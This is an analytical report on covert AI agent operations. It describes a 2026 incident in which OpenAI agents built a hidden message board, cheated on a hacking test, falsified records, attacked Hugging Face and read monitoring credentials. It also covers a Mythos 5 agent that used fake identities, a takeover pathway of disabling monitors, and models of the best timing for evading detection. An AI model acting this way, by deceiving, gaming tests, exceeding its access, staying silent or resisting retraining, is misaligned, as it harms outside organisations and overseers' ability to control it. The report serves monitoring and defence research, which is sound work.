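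Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, but part of its argument applies to AI acting for itself. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or warn others. If AI systems replaced them, a coup would need fewer human supporters. Forethought also considers secret loyalties, in which a company's chief executive orders AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation does the same to its successors, until some of them control military equipment. A misaligned AI could try to pass on its own aims in this way, but it would have a harder time without a chief executive's power to tell security staff to leave a project alone.

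### From a hidden deployment to control of a company

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, described a more specific pathway that August. Agents first secretly establish a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, then weaken the security and monitoring systems that could reveal it. As the company develops more capable models, the agents recruit them and try to make sure they share the group's aims. The new models hide and expand the deployment further.

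As the company hands more of its work to AI, the hidden group could eventually control both the company's operations and the development of future models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the group might be able to seize power by force. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step, establishing the rogue deployment, within about six months, but this was not a forecast of a takeover in that time.

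Cotra's pathway avoids several of the difficulties that exposed human operations. The company pays for the chips and electricity, so there is no secret data centre for a satellite to find. People go on improving the models, so the agents do not have to do it in secret. The hazard rate may also fall as the operation grows, because the agents use their early gains to disable the monitors.

An invented example shows how much the order of events matters. Suppose the hazard rate for detection is 50% a month while the monitors work and 1% a month after the agents disable them. If disabling them takes two months, the chance of staying hidden during that time is exp(−1), or 37%. The chance of then staying hidden for another three years is exp(−0.36), or 70%, which makes 26% overall. If the monitors had kept working, the chance of staying hidden for all 38 months would have been less than one in a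 hundred million. The chance of staying hidden therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agents can disable the monitors and how long that takes.

The hazard may not fall so smoothly. A monitor that stops reporting can attract attention, and faking its reports requires the agents to know what normal reports look like. Companies may also run separate monitors, so that disabling one leaves the others in place. Each new model might also expose the deployment. If each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that none of six successive models would expose it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The risk would be smaller if the agents could shape the new models' training, but they would then have to interfere with one of the most closely watched processes in the company.

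There is less evidence for the pathway's later steps than for the first. Cotra bases the concern largely on how quickly the scale, cooperation and deceptiveness of known incidents had grown over the previous six months, and judges that another jump of that size could motivate agents to try hard to maintain a covert deployment. That is an informed judgement about a trend with few data points. The agents in July had made little effort to hide from people, so it is unclear how well they would have done if they had tried. Companies might also respond to such incidents by giving agents less work, which would slow the later steps.

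### How small can sufficient preparation be?

The usual reply to the argument from open action is that preparation also leaves traces. Before it can act, an agent needs time to gather computing power, access and often accomplices, and it may also have to rehearse. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, since a plan that works on paper can fail on real machines. An AI could practise some steps in a simulation, or during the hacking exercises that developers use to measure its abilities, where the practice would look entirely normal. But it can't fully test whether the company's monitors would miss an attack without risking detection.

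Preparation and secrecy pull against each other. Suppose an agent prepares for a time *T* and then acts openly. The chance that it is still hidden by then is exp(−*hT*), where *h* is the hazard rate. Suppose also that its chance of winning in the open rises with preparation as 1 − exp(−*T*/τ). Here τ (the Greek letter tau) measures how much preparation the plan needs: after a time τ the chance of winning is 63%, and after 3τ it is 95%. The agent's overall chance is the product

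exp(−*hT*) × (1 − exp(−*T*/τ))

Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at the rate *h* and increases the second at a rate that keeps falling. The best moment to act is when the two rates are equal, which gives

*T* = τ ln(1 + 1/(*h*τ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares a plan that needs long preparation with one that needs very little.

| τ | Hazard rate per year | Best time to act | Still hidden by then | Wins in the open | Overall chance |
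|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.1 | 3.6 years | 70% | 83% | 58% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 years | 2 | 5 months | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| 1 month | 0.1 | 5 months | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 3 months | 87% | 96% | 84% |
| 1 month | 2 | 2 months | 72% | 86% | 62% |

Monitoring that is twenty times as good reduces the slow plan's chance from 58% to 8%, but the quick plan's only from 95% to 62%. Better monitoring also makes the agent act earlier and with less preparation. A developer would then see more open attempts that fail, and might wrongly conclude that its agents had become more dangerous.

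The overall chance depends only on the product *h*τ, so halving the necessary preparation helps the agent as much as halving the hazard rate. The calculation assumes that discovery ends the operation, but the Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead after newspapers had reported on the camps, and failed for other reasons. If the developer responds so slowly that a discovered agent can still act, the agent has no reason to act before it is discovered, and its overall chance becomes 1/(1 + *h*τ). For the slow plan at a hazard rate of 0.5, that doubles the chance from 25% to 50%.

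People who expect covert action to remain limited and people who fear a sudden takeover can therefore agree about detection and still disagree about *h*τ. Much depends on what an AI would need before people could no longer stop it. If it first had to replace the human workers in power stations and chip factories, it would need years of construction that nobody could miss. Cotra's pathway requires much less, because people keep running the power stations and factories for a company they think they control. No historical record exists from which to estimate how much preparation this pathway would take. The closest evidence is O'Rourke's comparison of methods, in which operations that used people already in powerful positions did far better than those that had to build up a force.

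An AI can also come to need less preparation without getting better at hiding. When a company lets agents approve changes to its security software, or an army lets them direct weapons, it openly gives them powers they would otherwise have had to acquire in secret. No monitor would flag this, because it is authorised.

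## The unauthorised operation by OpenAI agents in 2026

The largest known unauthorised operation by AI agents arose from OpenAI's training and testing in the spring and summer of 2026. Two reports describe it in detail. OpenAI's technical report covers the sequence of events and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. The case allows a rough test of how an operation's size, duration and number of participants expose it, though these agents made little effort to hide from people.

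### From a note to an attack

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages, asking for the file in case another agent had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, which turned the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had not been solved by any model, so some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198.

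Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log with more than 17,000 entries recording the attackers' actions. According to METR, about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off.

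Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute does not think such agents have gone rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries that talk of rogue AI obscures the human decisions behind these incidents, and OpenAI did give very persistent agents impossible tasks. But OpenAI also told each agent to use only one flaw in one program, and many agents attacked Hugging Face after writing in their reasoning that it was out of bounds.

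### Missed chances to stop it

OpenAI's report gives dates for most of the occasions on which somebody noticed the operation or could have.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents leave the first notes for one another | No reported reaction |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | No reported action |
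| 27 June | An alert flags scanning of the internal network | Staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the server, and a second alert follows | Staff rebuild the server, which erases the board |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume | Agents set up a new board within a day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out |
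| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert flags unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

People or monitors at OpenAI noticed part of the operation four times. The first was about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and the third was six days before it.

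On 27 June, the staff who investigated the alert also traced the scanning to its source, ExploitGym, and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so scanning that would have been alarming from an unknown intruder may have looked like ordinary work once the staff knew its source.

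The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it did not address the agents' behaviour. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered that they were talking to one another. When tests resumed, agents running on the research model soon found another way to leave messages. OpenAI had trained this model while the first board existed, and erasing the board could not undo that training. The company later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the model's training runs.

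The earlier formula for staying hidden treats exposure as the end of an operation. For this case it needs another factor:

rate of being stopped = rate of detection × chance that a detection leads to an effective response

OpenAI noticed the operation four times in the 68 days between the first note and the alert of 19 July, or about once every 17 days. The agents needed 60 days to reach Hugging Face. If every detection ended an operation, an operation detected at this rate would have a 3% chance of lasting 60 days. The chance would be 17% if half of detections did so, and 41% if only a quarter did, as in this case. One case can't establish such rates, especially one that became famous because it got so far. But the formula implies that doubling the chance of an effective response to each detection would have helped OpenAI as much as doubling its rate of detection.

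### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded quickly, cutting the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its servers. In its disclosure, it correctly blamed a system of autonomous AI agents but said it did not yet know which model was behind them.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out without knowing whose they were. The delay in identifying their owner mattered more to OpenAI, whose agents kept running for another six days. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, apparently without suspecting that its own agents might be responsible.

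The companies connected the agents to the attack almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Each company's evidence meant little until they compared it, as with the clues that identified Ana Montes.

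The response on 19 July also shows how much agents can do while people decide how to respond. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37, which would be a fast response to most human intruders. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but agents that wanted to disable it, as in Cotra's pathway to a takeover, would have had an obvious use for them.

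### What the operation's size gave away

The outage of 4 July is the clearest example of growth exposing an operation. A few notes in May had drawn little reaction, but by July the agents were sending so much traffic that the server failed, and the failure had to be investigated.

However, the operation's size did not reliably expose it. About 1,200 agents made heavy use of the second message board between 8 and 13 July, but OpenAI reports no alert of its own from that period. The rebuilt server may have handled the load better. If so, the outage depended on the capacity of one server, and a slightly smaller operation or a slightly better server might have produced no warning.

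The agents left almost no trace in chip or electricity use. OpenAI had started every agent and given it a computing budget, in some cases enough to run for days, so a meter reading or cloud bill would have matched the company's plans. The agents did not need to divert computing power because they could use their existing budgets for the unauthorised operation.

They also made no attempt to keep their activity small compared with normal use, although the square-root law would require this of an agent that wanted to stay hidden. The part of the server that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. From a sample of the rest, METR estimated that more than 90% came from agents cheating on hacking tasks and less than 5% from ordinary use. Somebody who knew what the server was for could have detected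 this without a statistical test, just by looking at its contents.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it detected the break-in from a pattern across several alerts that were weak signals individually. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the log in hours instead of days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but they refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open model on its own machines.

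Any agent that found the message board could read almost everything, including credentials, plans and the names of the agents in charge of each task. With so little compartmentalisation, a person who had read a single agent's transcript could probably have discovered the whole operation. This openness let the agents cooperate on a scale that would be difficult for a secretive group. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. But agents also overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another, after which some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

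### Participants who kept silent

None of the agents reported the operation to a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to report to, and others took their concerns to the message board. The tests gave them no obvious way to reach a person, although they didn't look for one either, so their silence may be due as much to the tests as to the agents themselves.

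A few days of silence would also be unremarkable among people. At the rate of recorded leaks from the Manhattan Project, about 0.75% per worker per year, a group of 1,200 people would have roughly a 12% chance of at least one leak in five days. The comparison is rough because the agents worked much faster than people and many did not run for the whole period.

The sample is also too small to show that agents never inform on one another. If each agent had an independent 0.23% chance of alerting somebody, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 1,300 did. At that rate, a company with a million similar runs a day would receive about 2,300 reports a day.

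The figures on who joined the attack are better evidence that copies behave alike. Of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, though some perhaps only briefly. So most of the roughly 500 agents that never took part were probably not present when it started.

There were a few exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and avoided it. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had made the proposal complied. Neither told a human about the hacking. The agents could openly post requests for help with little risk, since no reader was likely to report them. A human conspirator who approached hundreds of strangers in this way would probably be reported within a day.

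### Fooling a scorer that did not exist

Most of the agents' deception targeted an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would check their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating.

METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in falsifying these records, or around 50% under looser criteria. About 7% of the transcripts contained false passages, all of which looked like small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found the false passages in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if the monitors use different logs, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

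OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents, so they could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed. Because they believed the check was in place, they instead spent days looking for ways around it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. The threat of detection delayed the cheating but made the overall wrongdoing much larger, probably because many of these agents had no honest way to succeed.

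Agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding people. In some of the clearest cases of the latter, they gave malicious files harmless descriptions at Hugging Face. They also wrote openly about their plans in the chain of thought, apparently assuming that the scorer wouldn't read it. OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible for agents this open, but it is weak evidence about agents that expect somebody to read their reasoning.

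The case therefore doesn't show how long a determined attempt at concealment would last. Agents that hid from people would have been harder to find and would probably have avoided setting off some of the early warnings. But they couldn't have used an open message board with 1,200 participants or sent enough traffic to knock out a server, so they would probably have achieved less in the same time.

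### What the investigation left out

METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out the message boards in May, the later break-ins at OpenAI itself, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how it handled the incident. The history of missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which had outside security specialists check its key findings. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but it might have left some out.

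Many of the transcripts had gaps, and METR estimated that they contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for agents that used that board, so agents that communicated only elsewhere could be missing. OpenAI also removed some details to protect its intellectual property, although METR did not consider the unexplained cuts important to its conclusions.

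A bigger weakness may be that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave this work to agents running on the model, for which METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewing agent described a malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious.

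METR saw no sign that the reviewers lied, but it could not rule it out. Relying on them was a milder version of the FBI's mistake when it asked Robert Hanssen, who was himself a Soviet spy, to look for a Soviet spy in its ranks. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people depends partly on reviewers that may have been too charitable. It would be more reliable if a model from another developer had reached the same conclusion.

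### Large but fragile

METR had assessed the risk of such operations a few months earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially over the following months.

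The agreement behind this assessment was fairly weak, because any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could remove private information from the report. METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its findings. Its conclusion still fits what happened in July reasonably well.

The July operation did not quite meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started all the agents and could end their runs. Only the agents' cooperation and the attack were unauthorised. The operation involved 1,200 agents but was fragile. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity then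 fell sharply, and much of the attack was over about a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The operation did not, however, depend on any single agent surviving. Agents that were running out of budget passed their notes to others, and a later group rediscovered the board after 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. A company that shuts down every agent involved in an operation may therefore still have to find what they left behind.

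OpenAI erased the first board in a day and removed the second server from its research systems once it understood the problem, so these leftovers were not the hidden, lasting deployment METR had in mind. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026.

### Other incidents in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) soon had its own incident. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test on seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the 19 actions are not independent cases.

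This agent did try to deceive people. To get malicious code accepted into a public software project, it invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed that it was acting in a fictional scenario.

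The agent's attempt to hide helped AISI detect it. The agent sent traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. This concealed the source from outside websites, but AISI's security monitoring flagged the unusual connection. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, though the unauthorised activity had started three days earlier. AISI had no monitor designed to follow the test while it ran.

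A much smaller action took longer to come to light. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip that one model submitted to a police website in July. The company took about two months to detect and report it. A single tip does not strain a server or form a pattern, so a company is likely to find it only by searching its transcripts for that kind of behaviour.

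Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. In Meta's case, a testing error gave a model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Martin's explanation seems right for AISI but fits OpenAI's later account less well. OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning in these tests, but it had security alerts and did not act on them strongly enough.

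Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, tells Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. The behaviour of one AISI agent partly supports this. It left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used, much as OpenAI's agents had done. But all these tests asked agents to hack, often with safeguards off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work.

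Shaffer Shane and colleagues look for scheming incidents in public sources instead. This can find cases outside companies' own tests, but only those that somebody noticed and made public. As with exposed cartels, a rising count could mean more misbehaviour or just more reporting. A search in May or June would have found nothing about OpenAI's message boards, although hundreds of messages might already have been on the company's server.

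## Designing monitoring around detection limits

OpenAI's security tools flagged the agents' activity twice before the attack on Hugging Face, and both times the tests soon resumed. People who handle alerts learn to expect most of them to be harmless, because in a large company most are. A developer can partly change this through how it combines its monitors, sets their thresholds and decides who must act on an alert.

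### False alarms and second checks

Suppose a company has a million agent runs a day, and ten of them involve covert wrongdoing. A monitor that catches 80% of the covert runs and falsely flags 0.1% of the others raises about 1,008 alerts a day, of which eight are real. If a person needs 20 minutes to examine an alert, the company needs 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day, and they will see 125 false alarms for every covert run.

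Half of the alerts would be real only if the monitor's false alarm rate fell to eight in a million, which few monitors could achieve. Adding a second check that examines only the flagged runs is easier. Suppose this check also catches 80% of covert runs and has a false alarm rate of 1%, ten times the monitor's. It passes on about six of the eight real alerts and ten of the 1,000 false ones. Staff then receive about 16 alerts, more than a third of them real, and one person can examine them all in a day. However, the monitor and the check together miss nearly four of the ten covert runs, while the monitor alone missed two.

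The company could also send staff every run that either monitor flags. This would catch 96% of the covert runs if the monitors' misses were independent, but it would produce about 11,000 alerts a day.

All of these figures hold only if the monitors make their mistakes independently. The innocent runs that one monitor flags tend to be unusual, as when an agent tests passwords for a security engineer, so a similar monitor will often flag them too. If the second check flags 30% of these innocent runs instead of 1%, staff receive about 306 alerts, of which only 2% are real.

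Shared blind spots are most harmful when a company relies on one monitor to catch what another misses. If both monitors miss the same 20% of covert runs, using both catches 80%, the same as using one. Covert agents also choose their methods deliberately, so an agent that knows of a shared blind spot can confine its activity to it. The monitors may then catch nothing, however well they did in tests.

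In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In the online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a reader asked why a scheming model would report itself. The OpenAI researcher who had posted the results replied that several monitors, including older models, review every run, and that the usual problem with OpenAI's agents is that they are obsessed with completing the task. This is a reasonable argument for using a strong model as the monitor, but it relies on the kinds of misbehaviour that such monitors already find. Another reader pointed out that small models trained on a larger model's output may inherit its misalignment. Using different kinds of evidence, such as electricity meter readings, probably makes monitors more independent than using different models does, because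 a meter can be wrong but can't share an agent's aims.

Developers can afford to check every run only if the first check is cheap. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now begin with activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and cost far less than having a language model read everything. The companies built these probes to stop people from misusing models, so the results may not carry over to agents that hide things on their own initiative. The system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews runs, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally human review.

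Reviewers seem able to keep up with the alerts so far. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* reports that in about five months the coding monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs and sent roughly 1,000 moderate alerts to people, or about seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, and no alert reached the highest severity level. The false alarm rate must therefore have been below 0.01%. But a monitor can also have a low false alarm rate because it flags very little. The main evidence that this one flagged enough is that it found everything employees had reported on their own, and that evidence is weak if employees miss most of what agents do. By October, OpenAI was also testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

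### Starting from the harm

A company that sets its thresholds by the number of alerts its staff can handle will not learn whether those thresholds are low enough. The IAEA had a similar problem when it adopted a goal for missing plutonium based on what its measurements could detect. The alternative is to decide how much hidden activity would do serious harm, and then to check that

time to detect + time to respond < time to do serious harm

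For example, the continuous power test described earlier raises an alarm after about 96 hours (48,000 chip-hours) if an agent diverts 500 chips, and after about 1,000 hours (150,000 chip-hours) if it diverts 150. That is fast enough if the company is worried about agents secretly training a large model, which might take millions of chip-hours. But a misaligned copy running on sixteen chips for a month uses only about 11,500 chip-hours, so the test is far too slow to catch it, and the company has to look for something else, such as jobs that no employee requested.

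Some harms happen too fast for a person to be alerted and respond. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte. An agent could copy them to an outside computer in 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes nine days, which gives a daily check several chances to detect the copying before it is complete.

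Restrictions can also make monitors more sensitive, because they remove innocent explanations. An outside connection is weak evidence of misbehavior if agents browse the web all day. Since the attack, OpenAI has used technical controls to keep its high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, so any such connection is now strong evidence. It is also adding deceptive tripwires. A typical one is a fake password that no honest agent has a reason to use. This would work less well in a hacking test, where trying passwords may be part of the task.

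Pooling records from all teams and measuring the baseline well both lower the threshold further. Software updates keep changing the baseline, but a company can measure each change by running the same reference jobs before and after the update. If the monitor flags 1% of these jobs before an update and 1.1% afterwards, staff can attribute a rise of that size in the real workload to the update. The reference jobs take up chip time and have to resemble real work, so this is practical for only a small part of the workload.

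### Random inspections

Nobody can closely examine a million runs a day, but a developer can examine a random sample. Game theorists study this situation as the inspection game. In a simple version, an agent gains *G* if it misbehaves unseen, loses *L* if caught, and gains nothing by behaving well. If the chance of detection is *d*, misbehaving earns it on average

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*

This is negative, and the agent is therefore deterred, when

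*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the agent would lose nine times as much if caught as it could gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 10% to deter it. Inspections that find only 80% of misbehaviour would then have to cover 12.5% of runs, or 125,000 a day. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 40,000 hours a day, so AI models would have to do nearly all of the work. A much lower inspection rate can be enough against an operation with many steps. If the company inspects 1% of runs with the same 80% detection rate, an operation that needs 300 runs has a 91% chance of being caught, assuming that one discovery ends it and the inspections succeed or fail independently.

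Suppose the inspector decides afresh each day whether to look, an inspection costs *C*, and a missed violation costs *H*. Inspecting wastes money if the agent never misbehaves, and the agent will misbehave if nobody inspects. If inspections never miss, the only stable outcome is that the agent misbehaves with probability *C*/*H*, just often enough to make inspecting worth its cost. A harsher penalty *L* lets the inspector look less often but doesn't change this probability, a result that the political scientist George Tsebelis made well known in 1989.

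A developer can do better by committing to an inspection rate above *G*/(*G* + *L*) and keeping to it. Keeping to it is difficult because inspections that succeed as a deterrent find nothing, which looks like wasted effort. After a year without findings, a manager who needs the chips or the reviewers for something else will be tempted to cut the rate.

Another reader of OpenAI's monitoring results worried that publishing the share of monitored traffic could help a future model evade the monitors. The OpenAI researcher thought it was more important to make monitoring normal across the industry. In the inspection game, a monitoring rate can deter only an agent that knows it, which is one reason to publish the rate. That reasoning doesn't extend to telling agents which runs will be inspected or what kinds of work the monitors don't cover.

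Deterrence depends on the agent having something to lose. The condition above assumes that an agent that behaves well keeps what it has. If it expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon, it also loses something by waiting. Call that loss *W*. The condition then becomes

*d* > (*G* + *W*)/(*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the chance of detection needed to deter the agent rises from 10% when *W* is 0 to 60% when *W* is 5. When *W* is 9, the agent loses as much by waiting as by being caught, so no imperfect monitor can deter it. A developer could try to reduce *W*, for example by promising to store retired models instead of deleting them. This would help only if the model cared about being stored and believed the promise.

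A very large *G* has the same effect, so inspections are unlikely to deter an agent that expects success to put it beyond anyone's control. Some agents may not weigh consequences at all and may just repeat what training rewarded. Even agents that respond to a threat may respond badly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company in response to a perceived threat from a scorer that didn't exist. Where a single success would be disastrous, withholding the necessary access is safer than relying on the risk of detection to deter the agent.

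Inspecting logs has one advantage over staged tests of an AI model. The model may recognise a test and behave well, but it can't tell during a run whether somebody will read the log later.

### Alarms without owners

Bernard Madoff claimed to trade shares and options but paid his earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC received repeated complaints about him but failed to stop him. The most detailed warnings came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, who sent the SEC a list of about 30 red flags in 2005. The SEC's inspector general later counted two investigations and three examinations, none of which checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

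Much of what went wrong in the SEC's investigations of Madoff would also happen in a company with too many alerts. Two SEC offices examined his firm without knowing about each other until Madoff told one of them. Staff drafted a request to an industry regulator for his trading data but didn't send it because the data would have taken too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house, which records who owns which shares. He expected them to expose him within days, but they never checked the account. The fraud ended in December 2008, when investors tried to withdraw more money than he had and he confessed to his sons.

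Several police forces each had some of the warnings about Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. In June 1994 the group released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. For months, the police there focused on a local man who had reported the first casualties and whose wife was among the victims. In July, people living near one of Aum's sites in a different prefecture complained of foul fumes. Police later found traces of sarin in the soil there, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. No national force had the authority to take over the case, and the police were wary of moving against a registered religion.

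The Tokyo police became closely involved only after Aum members kidnapped a man in the city at the end of February. The police planned large raids for 22 March. Aum expected the raids and released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

Both cases look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The SEC receives many tips, and nobody remembers the ones it was right to drop. Even so, one simple check would probably have exposed Madoff if it had been someone's job to make it. The Japanese police had strong evidence against Aum by the end of 1994, but no one was responsible for putting it together and acting on it. The police also responded slowly enough for Aum to notice. Aum destroyed most of its sarin after the newspaper report, and the threat of a raid helped prompt the subway attack. A company that suspects its AI agents should therefore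 plan its response where the agents can't read about it, which is difficult if they have access to its email, and should stop them before it starts a long investigation.

### OpenAI's plan after the attack

Under OpenAI's plan, chain-of-thought monitors are supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and it intends to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

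On 19 July, the two 30-minute limits would have stopped the tests about an hour after the alert. The agents read OpenAI's stored secrets only after two hours and 40 minutes.

It is less clear that they would have helped on 27 June, when staff let the test continue despite a genuine alert. Staff might have made the same decision under a rule based only on whether an alert is false. OpenAI's planned list of severity triggers should help more, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which staff had seen that day.

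Monitoring coverage matters as much as response speed. In March, OpenAI was already monitoring nearly all its internal coding traffic and sending serious cases to people within 30 minutes, but the message boards developed in training runs and tests, where OpenAI did little monitoring. It now aims to monitor all work in which a model has access to tools.

Pausing on doubtful evidence is expensive if the only option is to stop everything. At $2 per chip per hour, pausing a cluster of 100,000 chips for an hour costs $200,000. Pausing one experiment that uses 1% of the chips costs $2,000, which is easy to justify even if most alerts are false. OpenAI is developing tools that can stop only the tests involving a particular type of work, agent or task.

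Monitoring and related safety work can take substantial computing power and delay training. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI has moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources away from training. Chief executive Sam Altman, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, says that much of this computing power went to alignment research as well as monitoring, so monitoring alone accounts for less than the reported percentage. OpenAI also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. A company with less money or a closer competitor might not accept such delays.

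At the end of September, OpenAI reported that agents had again reached the public internet without permission, the first known case since it had introduced the new measures. The company found and published the case itself, which is some evidence that its monitoring had improved, but outsiders can't tell how many others it missed.

### AI insiders in government

The US government has long monitored its own employees, and some researchers want it to monitor AI models in a similar way. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) points out that most US insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Meanwhile, the models are gaining more access. The US military runs some on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users.

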